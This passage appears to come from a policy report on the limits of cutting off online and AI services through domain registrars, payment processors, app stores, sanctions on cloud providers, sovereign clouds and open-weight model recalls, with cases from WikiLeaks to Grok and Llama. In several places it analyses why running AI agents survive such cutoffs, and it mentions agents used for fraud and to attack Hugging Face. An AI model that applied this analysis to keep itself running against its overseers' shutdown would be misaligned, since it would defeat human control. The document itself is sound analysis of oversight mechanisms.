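None of these measures stops the computation. If the insurer lost its domain name, policyholders could not upload photographs of damage, but the 200 agents would keep processing the claims they already had. The agents also use domain names to connect to the model and the bank. If the model's domain name stopped working, they would switch to the second supplier.

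| Case | What was cut | Time to effect | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Hosting, domain service and payments | Within ten days of the first leaked cables | The site, under other names |
| Gab, 2018 | Domain registration, hosting and payments | 24 hours' notice from the registrar | The site and its name, after a week offline |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | New installations in Italy | Less than 24 hours after a regulator's first questions | The website and the installed apps |
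| Civitai, 2025 | Card payments | Four days after Civitai announced it | The site |
| Grok, 2026 | Network access in Indonesia and Malaysia | One weekend | Access by VPN or another DNS service, and everywhere else |

### WikiLeaks and Gab

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010, and Amazon soon stopped hosting it. Its DNS provider, EveryDNS, cut it off on 2 December. Attackers were flooding WikiLeaks with traffic, and EveryDNS said this endangered service to its 500,000 other customers (Watters, *The Weakest Link*, 2010). PayPal froze WikiLeaks' account the next day, citing its rule against encouraging illegal activity. eWeek reported that MasterCard, Visa Europe and the Swiss bank PostFinance had also frozen WikiLeaks' accounts within ten days of the first cables' release.

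WikiLeaks solved the technical problems quickly. It moved to a Swiss domain name, WikiLeaks.ch, and by the time of eWeek's report it was using 14 name servers from 11 companies in eight countries. It also had complete copies of the site, called mirrors, on other servers. *Hugo Black Lecture Part V* (2011), a legal commentary on Balkinization, argues that the US government did not seek a court order against WikiLeaks largely because nobody could have blocked every copy.

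WikiLeaks found money much harder to replace than hosting and domain service, whose loss had not stopped it from publishing. In October 2011, ten months after losing payment services, it suspended publication to concentrate on raising funds. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the refusal of Bank of America, Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and Western Union to handle donations had destroyed 95% of its revenue, according to the BBC's *Struggling Wikileaks stops publishing classified files*. Assange was asking for donations when he gave this figure.

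On 27 October 2018, a gunman who had posted on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. GoDaddy, the registrar of Gab.com, gave the network 24 hours to move its domain to another registrar, according to DW's *Gab goes dark after Pittsburgh attack* (2018). The hosting company Joyent and the payment processors PayPal and Stripe also dropped Gab. The site returned on 4 November after a week offline, with Epik as its registrar, according to Reuters' *Gab.com back up after week offline following Pittsburgh shooting* (2018).

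Gab was buying Gab.com in instalments, and an escrow company held the domain until Gab had paid the full $220,000. *Rob Monster explains why GAB.com is now registered with Epik* (2018) points out that the choice of a new registrar was therefore mostly up to the escrow company and the seller. The domain went first to Uniregistry and then to Epik. GoDaddy's decision may account for only part of the week offline, because Gab also needed a new web host before the site could run.

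### DeepSeek in Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its chatbot app became popular around the world. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The regulator gave the company 20 days to answer, but the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores within 24 hours.

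DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, on 29 January 2025 that it had itself removed its app from the Google and Apple app stores, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). Xinhua attributed the removal to the Italian state in its headline, *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025). DeepSeek also claimed that it had never entered the Italian market and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and warned of fines and criminal penalties.

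The app was therefore gone from the app stores before the order existed, and the order did not remove the rest of the service. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the website was still open and registered users could log in. New users had trouble signing up, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks. Some weeks later, the website and the installed apps still worked in Italy, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

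The Garante then wrote to Aiip, an association of Italian internet providers that does not include large providers such as TIM and Fastweb. The Garante described the violation but could not demand a block, because Italian law let the authorities order blocks against pirated films and illegal gambling but not against breaches of privacy law. Aiip said it was willing to talk, but it did not block anything.

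Italy's competition authority asked DeepSeek for less than the Garante had, and secured more cooperation. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case in January 2026, a year after the Garante's order, in return for commitments from DeepSeek, including one to show warnings and terms in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that DeepSeek risked a fine of up to €10 million if it broke these commitments.

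### Civitai's card processor

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and can generate images. The news outlet 404 Media repeatedly showed that people were using the site to make sexual images of others without their consent. In early May 2025, Civitai banned some adult content and tightened its rules on images of real people because its payment processor, which it did not name, had asked for changes.

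Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving the site anyway. On Monday 19 May, Civitai announced that card payments would stop that Friday, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The site stayed up, and members whose subscriptions lapsed got 60 days instead of the usual 30 before they lost access to their stored content.

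Within days Civitai went further and banned all content depicting real people. It called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users asked why it did not reverse the earlier changes, which had failed to keep the processor. Civitai answered that reversing them would immediately end any chance of accepting card payments again.

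In mid-July Civitai was still running without a card processor. The pressure had changed what it allowed on its site, which no regulator had done, but could not affect the models that people had already downloaded. The pressure may also have influenced competitors. That month a similar site, Tensor.Art, announced its own restrictions, citing the requirements of credit card organisations and regulators.

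### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X and as a separate app. Around the start of 2026, X users were getting it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 and 9 January | X replies to Malaysia's communications regulator |
| 9 January | Three US senators publish a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok |
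| 10 January | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks it |
| By 15 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to undress them |
| 19 January | Grok still works in both countries for people who use a VPN or change their DNS settings |
| Some time in January | Apple rejects an update of the Grok app and threatens to remove the app |

The Malaysian regulator objected that X's replies relied on users to report bad images and did not address the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive. The regulator said the block would last until X had effective safeguards. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) describes how easily people got around both countries' blocks. Even a block that nobody in Malaysia could get around would not have stopped someone in another country from giving Grok a Malaysian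 woman's photograph.

Apple's part became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had written to the senators. Apple wrote that it had contacted the developers because of complaints and news coverage. It then reviewed new versions of both apps and found that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it might remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Grok's developer made more changes, and Apple approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

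The senators' letter and both national blocks came before X's announcement. Apple's threat may have come before or after it, since published accounts date the threat only to January. X was under pressure from several sources that week, so nobody outside the company can say which one made it act.

The evidence that Apple influenced the Grok app is better, because Apple rejected one version and approved another only after changes. It got these changes without removing the app from anyone's phone. Apple could also have cut off new iPhone users worldwide, whereas the two blocks covered two countries. But Apple's letter defended its own conduct, and does not prove that the approved version prevented all such images.

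### Why some operators give in

These measures work by taking away an operator's customers or money, so their effect depends on how much the operator needs either. Suppose an image service takes in $1 million a month by card, spends $700,000 a month on computing and has $2.1 million in the bank. If it loses its payment processor and finds no other income, it can cover its computing bill for three months. It will probably change its rules well before then. A fraudster who runs one agent on $50 of rented computing a day, and has already been paid in cryptocurrency, loses nothing when a card processor closes an account.

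Operators can also stay online by moving to another supplier. There are hundreds of domain registrars, and Gab needed only one that would accept it. App stores and card networks are harder to replace, because phone users have far fewer app stores to choose from and the few card networks share many rules. This is probably why WikiLeaks recovered its web presence in days but not its donations, and why Civitai gave up popular content just to keep talking to payment companies.

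A foreign company with no office in the country may not care much about losing a single market. DeepSeek lost new app users in Italy and seems to have accepted that, at least for a while. It cooperated later, when an authority wanted on-screen warnings and could fine it for breaking its promises. Complying also took little work. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post (republished in The Star) that DeepSeek could change its interface and terms fairly easily, but that technical improvements were "harder to guarantee".

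An agent that is already running is even less exposed. It does not need an app store or new customers, because it has no public app and somebody has already given it a task. Removing ChatGPT from every phone would not have interrupted the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Payment companies and registrars can still block particular actions. A processor can refuse a purchase that an agent tries to make with a company card, and a registrar can suspend a domain name that an agent uses for a fake bank website. The agent keeps running in both cases and may try another card or register another name, though payment records may help identify who is paying for the machines it runs on.

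### Pressure or censorship?

The case for using these intermediaries is that they can act quickly against a company that a court or regulator cannot easily reach. Indonesia and Malaysia could not rewrite Grok's software, but they could make it harder to use within days. App stores and payment companies already have rules against sexualised images of children. In Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators argued that Apple and Google would make "a mockery" of their rules if they did not apply them to Grok. Both companies also tell courts that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly, so it is fair to expect them to act when an app produces such images.

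The argument against such cutoffs is that they let a few companies cripple a lawful service without a hearing. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything when it lost its hosting and payment services. MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) reports that the companies cut their ties "amid intense U.S. government pressure", although Amazon denied that this was why it did so. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler warned that two bills against copyright infringement, considered in Congress in 2010 and 2011, would have given the same method legal backing. The bills, neither of which became law, would have protected companies from liability for cutting off a suspect site, with little procedure for deciding which sites were suspect.

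The senators' letter shows how app stores' power to remove apps can serve different politicians. The senators complained that Apple and Google had been slow to act on Grok but, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, had quickly removed apps that let people lawfully report immigration officers' activities. In September 2026 Apple still said it had removed one of these apps, ICEBlock, for safety reasons, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). In November US lawmakers were pressing Apple again, this time to remove apps that make nude images of people without their consent.

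Secrecy makes these decisions hard to check. The public learned of Apple's threat to Grok about three months later, and Civitai's users never learned which processor set the conditions. By contrast, the Garante published its order with reasons and legal grounds, and DeepSeek had 60 days to challenge it in court. The order was the most accountable measure in the five cases, but DeepSeek's website stayed open.

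The First Amendment did not help Parler against Amazon, but it does protect a business from officials who coerce its suppliers. In 2015 an Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, and both did. In *Backpage.com v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered him to stop making such threats. The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. Officials may still try to persuade suppliers, and an operator may find it hard to prove that a private phone call contained a threat.

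A statement published by WL Central (2010), a website that followed the WikiLeaks affair, proposed a much stricter rule. It said that only a court should authorise the blocking of information online, and that companies should limit donations to a customer only after a court has found that the customer broke the law. This would have protected WikiLeaks, but it would also have let Grok keep producing images of children until a court ruled. A temporary measure with published reasons and a hearing within days would deal with both problems better. In Italy, internet providers have to block a site only where a statute provides for it. That is also a useful check, though it left the Garante with an order it could not enforce.

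## Cloud services cut off for sanctions or politics, and the turn to sovereign clouds

In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit each lost some Microsoft services for political reasons. The first two cases stemmed from sanctions and the third from Microsoft's own terms of service. Only the Israeli case is known to have involved AI services, but large customers often buy email, storage and AI from the same cloud provider, so they can lose all three in a dispute over one.

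When a government puts a customer on a sanctions list, every supplier under its jurisdiction has to stop serving that customer. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 instead named one supplier, and all its customers lost the model. With sanctions, the government doesn't need to know which services the customer uses, because suppliers check the list themselves and decide what it requires. They know they face penalties if they interpret it too narrowly.

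### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the website Justice Info, explains that Americans and American companies may not give a listed person financial, material or technological services. Violators risk 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

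Court staff said in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, Associated Press). Microsoft (2025) told Danish media on 28 May that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", but that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC". Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to reporters in June.

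The denial doesn't contradict the report, because it concerns the court as a whole and the report concerned one man's account. But it leaves open who disabled that account. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision and that an employer can switch its own users on and off, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report by The Register, says Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. The summary does not make clear what was inaccurate, since it also says Microsoft maintains that the court made the decisions about user access.

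Lawfare calls the case an ambiguous precedent, which seems right about who disabled the account. The cause is less ambiguous. Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, pointed out that Khan had no reason to give up his account, and nobody claims he would have lost it without the sanctions.

Khan could replace his email provider, but the court's evidence systems would be much harder to replace. His office uses RelativityOne, a cloud service for reviewing evidence, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract with a Chicago company. It also collects reports of crimes through OTPLink, an online service that uses AI to help staff sort them. Microsoft has helped build the wider evidence system, and the court made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to leave. On 31 October 2025, the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German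 public company. It was still using other Microsoft products in early 2026.

On 9 October 2026, the United States put sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* reports that the court has 180 days to address American "concerns", after which US businesses and banks may no longer deal with it. Until April 2027, general licences (blanket permissions from the US government) allow many ongoing transactions. One covers email, web hosting and video conferencing.

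Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish news report from November, describes the sanctions as already disrupting the court's use of Microsoft services. The licences make a legal ban on the court's email unlikely before April. But they might not cover an analysis tool, and a worried supplier might stop service before it is legally required to.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. The EU put sanctions on Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025. In response, Microsoft cut off the company's email, Teams chat and video service, and access to its own data. Microsoft did this even though Nayara had bought the services from Microsoft's Indian company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

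EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, but they don't automatically bind an American company's subsidiary in India. Microsoft may have worried about its European companies, staff or data centres if any of them helped to provide the service. S&P Global reported that Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction under India's arbitration law, which lets a court protect one side while arbitrators settle the dispute. The court issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court closed the case, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and said Nayara could return to court.

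The Free Press Journal dates the cutoff to the same Monday as the court's notice, but it may have come earlier. If the EU's listing caused the cutoff, the cutoff came no earlier than the listing, so the outage lasted between two and twelve days. Nayara said its business had continued without disruption. It had to reduce refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

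No court ruled on whether EU law required Microsoft to cut off the services. Microsoft quickly restored them, which suggests it was not certain that the law did, because otherwise it would have been knowingly breaking the sanctions. *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reports that Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the services running, so it may also have received some reassurance from Brussels.

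### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September Microsoft (2025) published *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, in which Smith told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

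No government had ordered this. Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages rather than the ministry's files, because Microsoft respects its customers' privacy. They found evidence that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services.

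The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy promises, and Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting. As with Parler, the cloud provider relied on outsiders to learn what a customer was doing. Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after the article.

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, whereas Amazon had suspended Parler's whole account. It is less clear how complete Microsoft's cutoff was, because the unit had time to copy its recordings elsewhere during seven weeks of publicity. Smith did not say whether it had done so.

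| | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy | Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US government imposed the sanctions; accounts differ on who disabled the email | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Legal ground | US sanctions | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Microsoft's terms of service |
| How long it lasted | No reported restoration | Between 2 and 12 days | No end date announced |
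| What the customer could do | Use a Swiss email provider | Sue in an Indian court | Negotiate, or move to another provider |

### When two states give opposite orders

A cloud provider with subsidiaries in several countries may have to stop a service under one country's law and continue it under another's. Suppose a German ministry runs an AI assistant on Microsoft's cloud in Frankfurt, and the US government sanctions the ministry. If Microsoft's German subsidiary keeps serving the ministry, the American parent risks prosecution. If the subsidiary stops, the ministry can sue for breach of contract, and a German court might order the service restored.

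The outcome probably depends on which state can hurt the company more. Charlie Maynard, another of the MPs who questioned Milward, said the US government had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". Milward replied that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. That is a good reason to expect Microsoft to resist, but it is little help in predicting what happens if resistance fails. Microsoft restored Nayara's services, perhaps because EU law had less power over an Indian subsidiary than a Delhi court did.

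The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, wants the EU to use it, according to IO+'s *How a French judge exposes your tech dependency* (2026). Guillou has lost his Visa card and access to Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. European banks and technology companies also enforce the American sanctions because they fear American fines. He says that one American company in a chain of suppliers can block a whole service.

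The statute would give a European bank a legal reason to keep serving Guillou, but it would not protect the bank from the American fine. A bank with a large business in New York might therefore prefer to stop serving him and pay a European fine.

The Netherlands has treaty duties to help the ICC work, because it hosts the court. In July 2025, two Dutch ministers, Veldkamp and van Marum, told members of parliament that the Netherlands nevertheless recognises American jurisdiction over American companies, and that it was up to those companies to decide how to deal with their own country's sanctions law (*Beantwoording vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk (CDA)*, 2025).

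The Dutch government had raised its concerns with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It was also talking to companies to prevent overcompliance, which means doing more than the sanctions require. These talks could keep some services running, but not those that the sanctions clearly forbid.

### Microsoft's promise to fight in court

In April 2025, shortly before the news about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reports that the company has since put this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The promise binds the American parent as well as its subsidiaries.

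The promise would not have helped any of the three customers. Khan's court, the ICC, is an international organisation, Nayara is an Indian company, and in the Israeli case Microsoft made the decision itself. Private European companies, such as the insurer with 200 claims agents, aren't covered either. Even when a government is covered, the promise might not extend to a single employee. Microsoft says it never suspended services to the ICC, even though Khan had no email, and it could say the same about a ministry if one official lost their account.

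Microsoft could also keep its promise to contest an order and still cut off the customer, because it would have to obey the order during the court case unless a judge quickly suspended it. Anthropic needed almost four weeks to win its injunction against the Pentagon's blacklisting, and most ministries could not wait that long for their email.

Still, the promise has some value, because a government that expects a lawsuit may write a narrower order or not issue one at all. Microsoft cites four cases it brought against the Obama administration, including over the privacy of customers' data. Without such a clause, a company might decide not to fight its own government for a foreign customer.

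The flyingpenguin blog post *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* objects that the promise covers orders to cut off a customer but not orders to hand over the customer's data. The distinction is useful because different laws govern the two kinds of order. But Microsoft has separately promised to challenge demands for European customers' data when it has a legal basis to do so, and it repeated that promise in the same announcement.

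Microsoft also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners would have the legal right to use if Microsoft lost in court and had to suspend services. Storing the code in advance is safer than promising to send it in an emergency, when an American order might forbid the transfer. The partners would still need data centres, the customers' data and engineers who understand the code. Microsoft has since agreed with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, to help customers continue in a crisis. Neither company has had to use the arrangement in a real cutoff.

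### What each layer of a sovereign cloud protects

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service built so that a foreign government or parent company cannot easily interrupt it or reach its data. Providers use the term for quite different products, so a buyer needs to check each layer of the service separately.

| Layer | Local arrangement | What it helps against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
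| Ownership | A local company owns the service | A foreign order to a parent company | The local owner may comply anyway, out of fear of sanctions |
| Staff | Local residents run the machines | A foreign order to engineers abroad | A foreign owner can still give the staff instructions |
| Location | The data centre is in the country | Foreign seizure of the machines | Somebody abroad may be able to disable the service remotely |
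| Software updates | Local engineers hold the code and can repair it | A ban on sending new versions | They may not keep up with new security flaws |
| Licences | Open-source software, or rights granted in advance | A supplier that withdraws permission to use its software | The software may need to contact a foreign licence server |
| Chips | Spare processors, already installed | A ban on selling new ones | The cloud cannot grow, and chips wear out |

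Location is the easiest layer to advertise and one of the weakest protections against a cutoff. Microsoft and Milward both say that Microsoft's European data centres are "not on wheels", or words to that effect, meaning that nobody can take them away, but a provider can close an account without moving the data centre. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions even though the Israeli ministry's storage was in the Netherlands.

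Location matters more for AI services when a country hosts only some of the models. Milward told the MPs that Azure offered about 10,000 AI services, and that 1,800 of them were available from a model based in Britain. British customers could use the rest from data centres abroad, so those services depended on foreign machines and networks even if the customer's own software ran in London.

Local staff help when they can refuse an instruction. Microsoft now requires people living in Europe to approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to systems that hold European customers' data. It has also given its European business a board of only European nationals. These measures make secret access harder, but Microsoft still owns the business and can replace the directors. The board might delay an American order long enough for a court to hear the case, but it is unlikely to win a long dispute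 with Microsoft.

Encryption keys that only the customer holds keep the provider from reading its files, but the provider can still refuse to run the service.

### An American cloud in Europe or a European one?

Microsoft's ordinary European cloud is American-owned, and so is Amazon's AWS European Sovereign Cloud. In France, the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud and office software under French control. Delos does the same for the German public sector, with German data centres and staff. A third option is a European company that runs open-source software such as openDesk. The three designs would probably respond to an order as follows:

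| Order | American-owned cloud in Europe | European-owned cloud with Microsoft's software | European-owned cloud with open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington forbids American companies to serve a customer | Stops, unless a court suspends the order | Keeps running, though Microsoft may have to end its support | Keeps running |
| Washington bans software updates and licences for Europe | Depends on the owner's copies and rights in Europe | Runs for a while, with growing security risks | Loses little, if European engineers can maintain it |
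| Washington bans sales of new AI chips to Europe | Runs on the chips it has | Runs on the chips it has | Runs on the chips it has |
| Washington makes an American developer withdraw a model | Loses the model if the developer or cloud provider can withdraw it | Loses the model if it runs on the developer's servers | Loses the model if it runs on the developer's servers |
| A court in the host country orders a shutdown | Stops | Stops | Stops |

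For a ministry worried about sanctions, local ownership makes the biggest immediate difference. An order to Microsoft does not bind Bleu's French owners in the same way, and Microsoft's engineers do not run Bleu's data centres. But Bleu needs Microsoft's updates, so it would become more vulnerable the longer a dispute lasted. Open-source software reduces that dependence, but the customer has to pay somebody to maintain it, and staff have to learn new programs.

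European owners can also give in to US pressure. Capgemini and Orange do business outside France, so if Washington threatened everyone who served a particular customer, they would have to weigh that customer against their other interests. Guillou's experience with European banks suggests that some companies would drop the customer without a court order.

A sovereign cloud may not protect the AI part of a service. If the insurer moved its orchestration software to a locally owned cloud but still sent requests to Fable 5 on American servers, an order like the one of June 2026 would cut off its agents' access to that model, though its website and records would stay available.

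Microsoft also sells Azure Local, a version of its cloud that runs on customers' own machines. Milward said it could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say that Microsoft's sovereign products can run AI models with no outside connection. The supplier cannot switch off a disconnected copy but can withhold new versions, as with Claude on the Pentagon's closed networks.

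The same protection makes it harder for a foreign government to stop a harmful service. If AI agents on a German-owned cloud attacked an American hospital, the US government could not order an American parent company to close the account. It would have to ask the cloud provider or the German government, which could order a shutdown under German law, but the request would add time that the hospital might not have. A country that buys a sovereign cloud to avoid unwanted foreign orders therefore also needs officials who can respond quickly to justified requests.

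### How quickly Europe can change providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews. Veldkamp and van Marum called complete European digital independence impossible, undesirable and unnecessary, because open trade makes countries depend on one another and much of this dependence is beneficial. The Dutch government planned to examine a sovereign cloud for certain public services and to work with other European countries on alternatives to the three companies. Stricter rules might also keep some government services out of public clouds.

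That is a sensible way to divide the work. A benefits office or a court cannot go offline for a week as a museum's website can, so the most expensive protection should go to the services people need every day. Ownership and updates deserve particular attention in those services, because keeping a data centre in the right country does little about either.

American officials may also be trying to slow the move away from American suppliers. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, said he saw the licence for the ICC's internet services as an attempt to avoid giving Europe's digital sovereignty movement "more ammunition". If he is right, the threat of losing European customers already restrains American sanctions a little. But the licence is temporary, and the US government decides whether to renew it.

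The Dutch ministers warned that reducing these dependencies would take years. The ICC confirmed its move to openDesk in October 2025, and its American licences run until April 2027, which gives it about 18 months to replace its office software. It also has to find somewhere to store its evidence.

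## Open-weight models run on the user's own machines

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. Weights are files, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on a machine that never contacts the developer. The developer therefore can't cut off access by rejecting a key or shutting down a server. Anthropic similarly can't withdraw the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but it knows which customer has them. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has a copy, because people who download it can pass it on.

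If the insurer ran its 200 claims agents on an open-weight model on computers in its own building, neither the developer nor a cloud provider could stop the agents. Meta and the image-software company Runway both found that removing a model from a website does little about copies elsewhere.

### Meta's takedown notices

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other. No central server holds the file, so there was no single company Meta could ask to remove it. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA was easy to download from various BitTorrent links, and that someone had proposed adding one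 to Meta's GitHub page.

Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, which do respond to complaints. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice. On 20 March a contractor sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub. The notice named one repository, which contained a script for downloading all four models, and claimed that most of other users' copies of it also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub therefore acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

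The user filed a counter-notice to the takedown, arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the content unless the copyright owner sues. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. No court therefore ruled in this dispute on whether copyright protects a model's weights.

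A lawsuit might have kept the script off GitHub, but people could still have downloaded the model through BitTorrent. In June 2023 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Meta later released its models under a licence that allowed much broader use, so it had little reason to pursue the leaked copies.

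### Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that Runway published on Hugging Face in 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a LAION database used to train such models contained links to sexual images of children. It also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images. LAION withdrew the database immediately, but the model stayed online for another eight months.

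Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stability AI, another company involved with the model, had once asked Hugging Face to remove the same page as a leak of its intellectual property, but later withdrew the request (Hugging Face discussion thread, *Legal issue(s)*).

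By 7 September 2024 a replacement page with the same model was available on the same site. In November 2025 that page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads. The figure counts downloads, not people, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly, but the model was clearly still in use. Other copies remained too:

| Copy | Form |
|---|---|
| Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* | The original file, plus a converted version |
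| Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* | Converted for Apple's software |
| OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov* | Converted for the OpenVINO toolkit |
| DeepInfra | Offered by a commercial hosting company |

Runway is not known to have asked anyone to delete these copies, so the case doesn't show how much a determined recall could achieve. Hugging Face could probably have removed many of them. Comfy-Org says its main file has the same hash, or digital fingerprint, as Runway's, and a website can search for a hash automatically. But converting a model to another format changes its hash, so the search would miss converted versions, as well as every copy on a private computer.

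Users can also upload a banned model to another site. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, users put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### What a licence can and cannot do

Most open-weight models come with a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 lets the company terminate a user's rights for any breach, and the user must then delete the model, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. A version of the Llama licence that CrowdStrike reprints also gives users ownership of the modified versions they create, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. ConductAtlas reads the duty to delete as covering modified versions too, though a user might cite that ownership as a reason to keep one.

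The clause gives Meta the right to demand deletion and grounds to sue if the user refuses. This is likely to work against an identifiable business. The insurer's lawyers would probably make it comply, because the model isn't worth a court case. Public projects may comply too. After a legal notice from Meta in 2026, the Heretic software project deleted modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

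But Meta cannot use the clause to delete a file, and can enforce it only against people it can find. People who downloaded the first LLaMA through BitTorrent never accepted a licence. Someone already risking prison for fraud has little reason to worry about breaching a contract.

The clause also applies only when a user has breached the licence. Suppose Meta discovered that a model was dangerously good at helping people make weapons. A hospital that used the model only to summarise patients' notes would have broken no rule, so Meta could ask it to stop but could not use this clause to terminate its licence. To recall a model for safety reasons, a developer would need a clause that allows recalls, and the recall would still work only if users complied.

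### How much hardware a model needs

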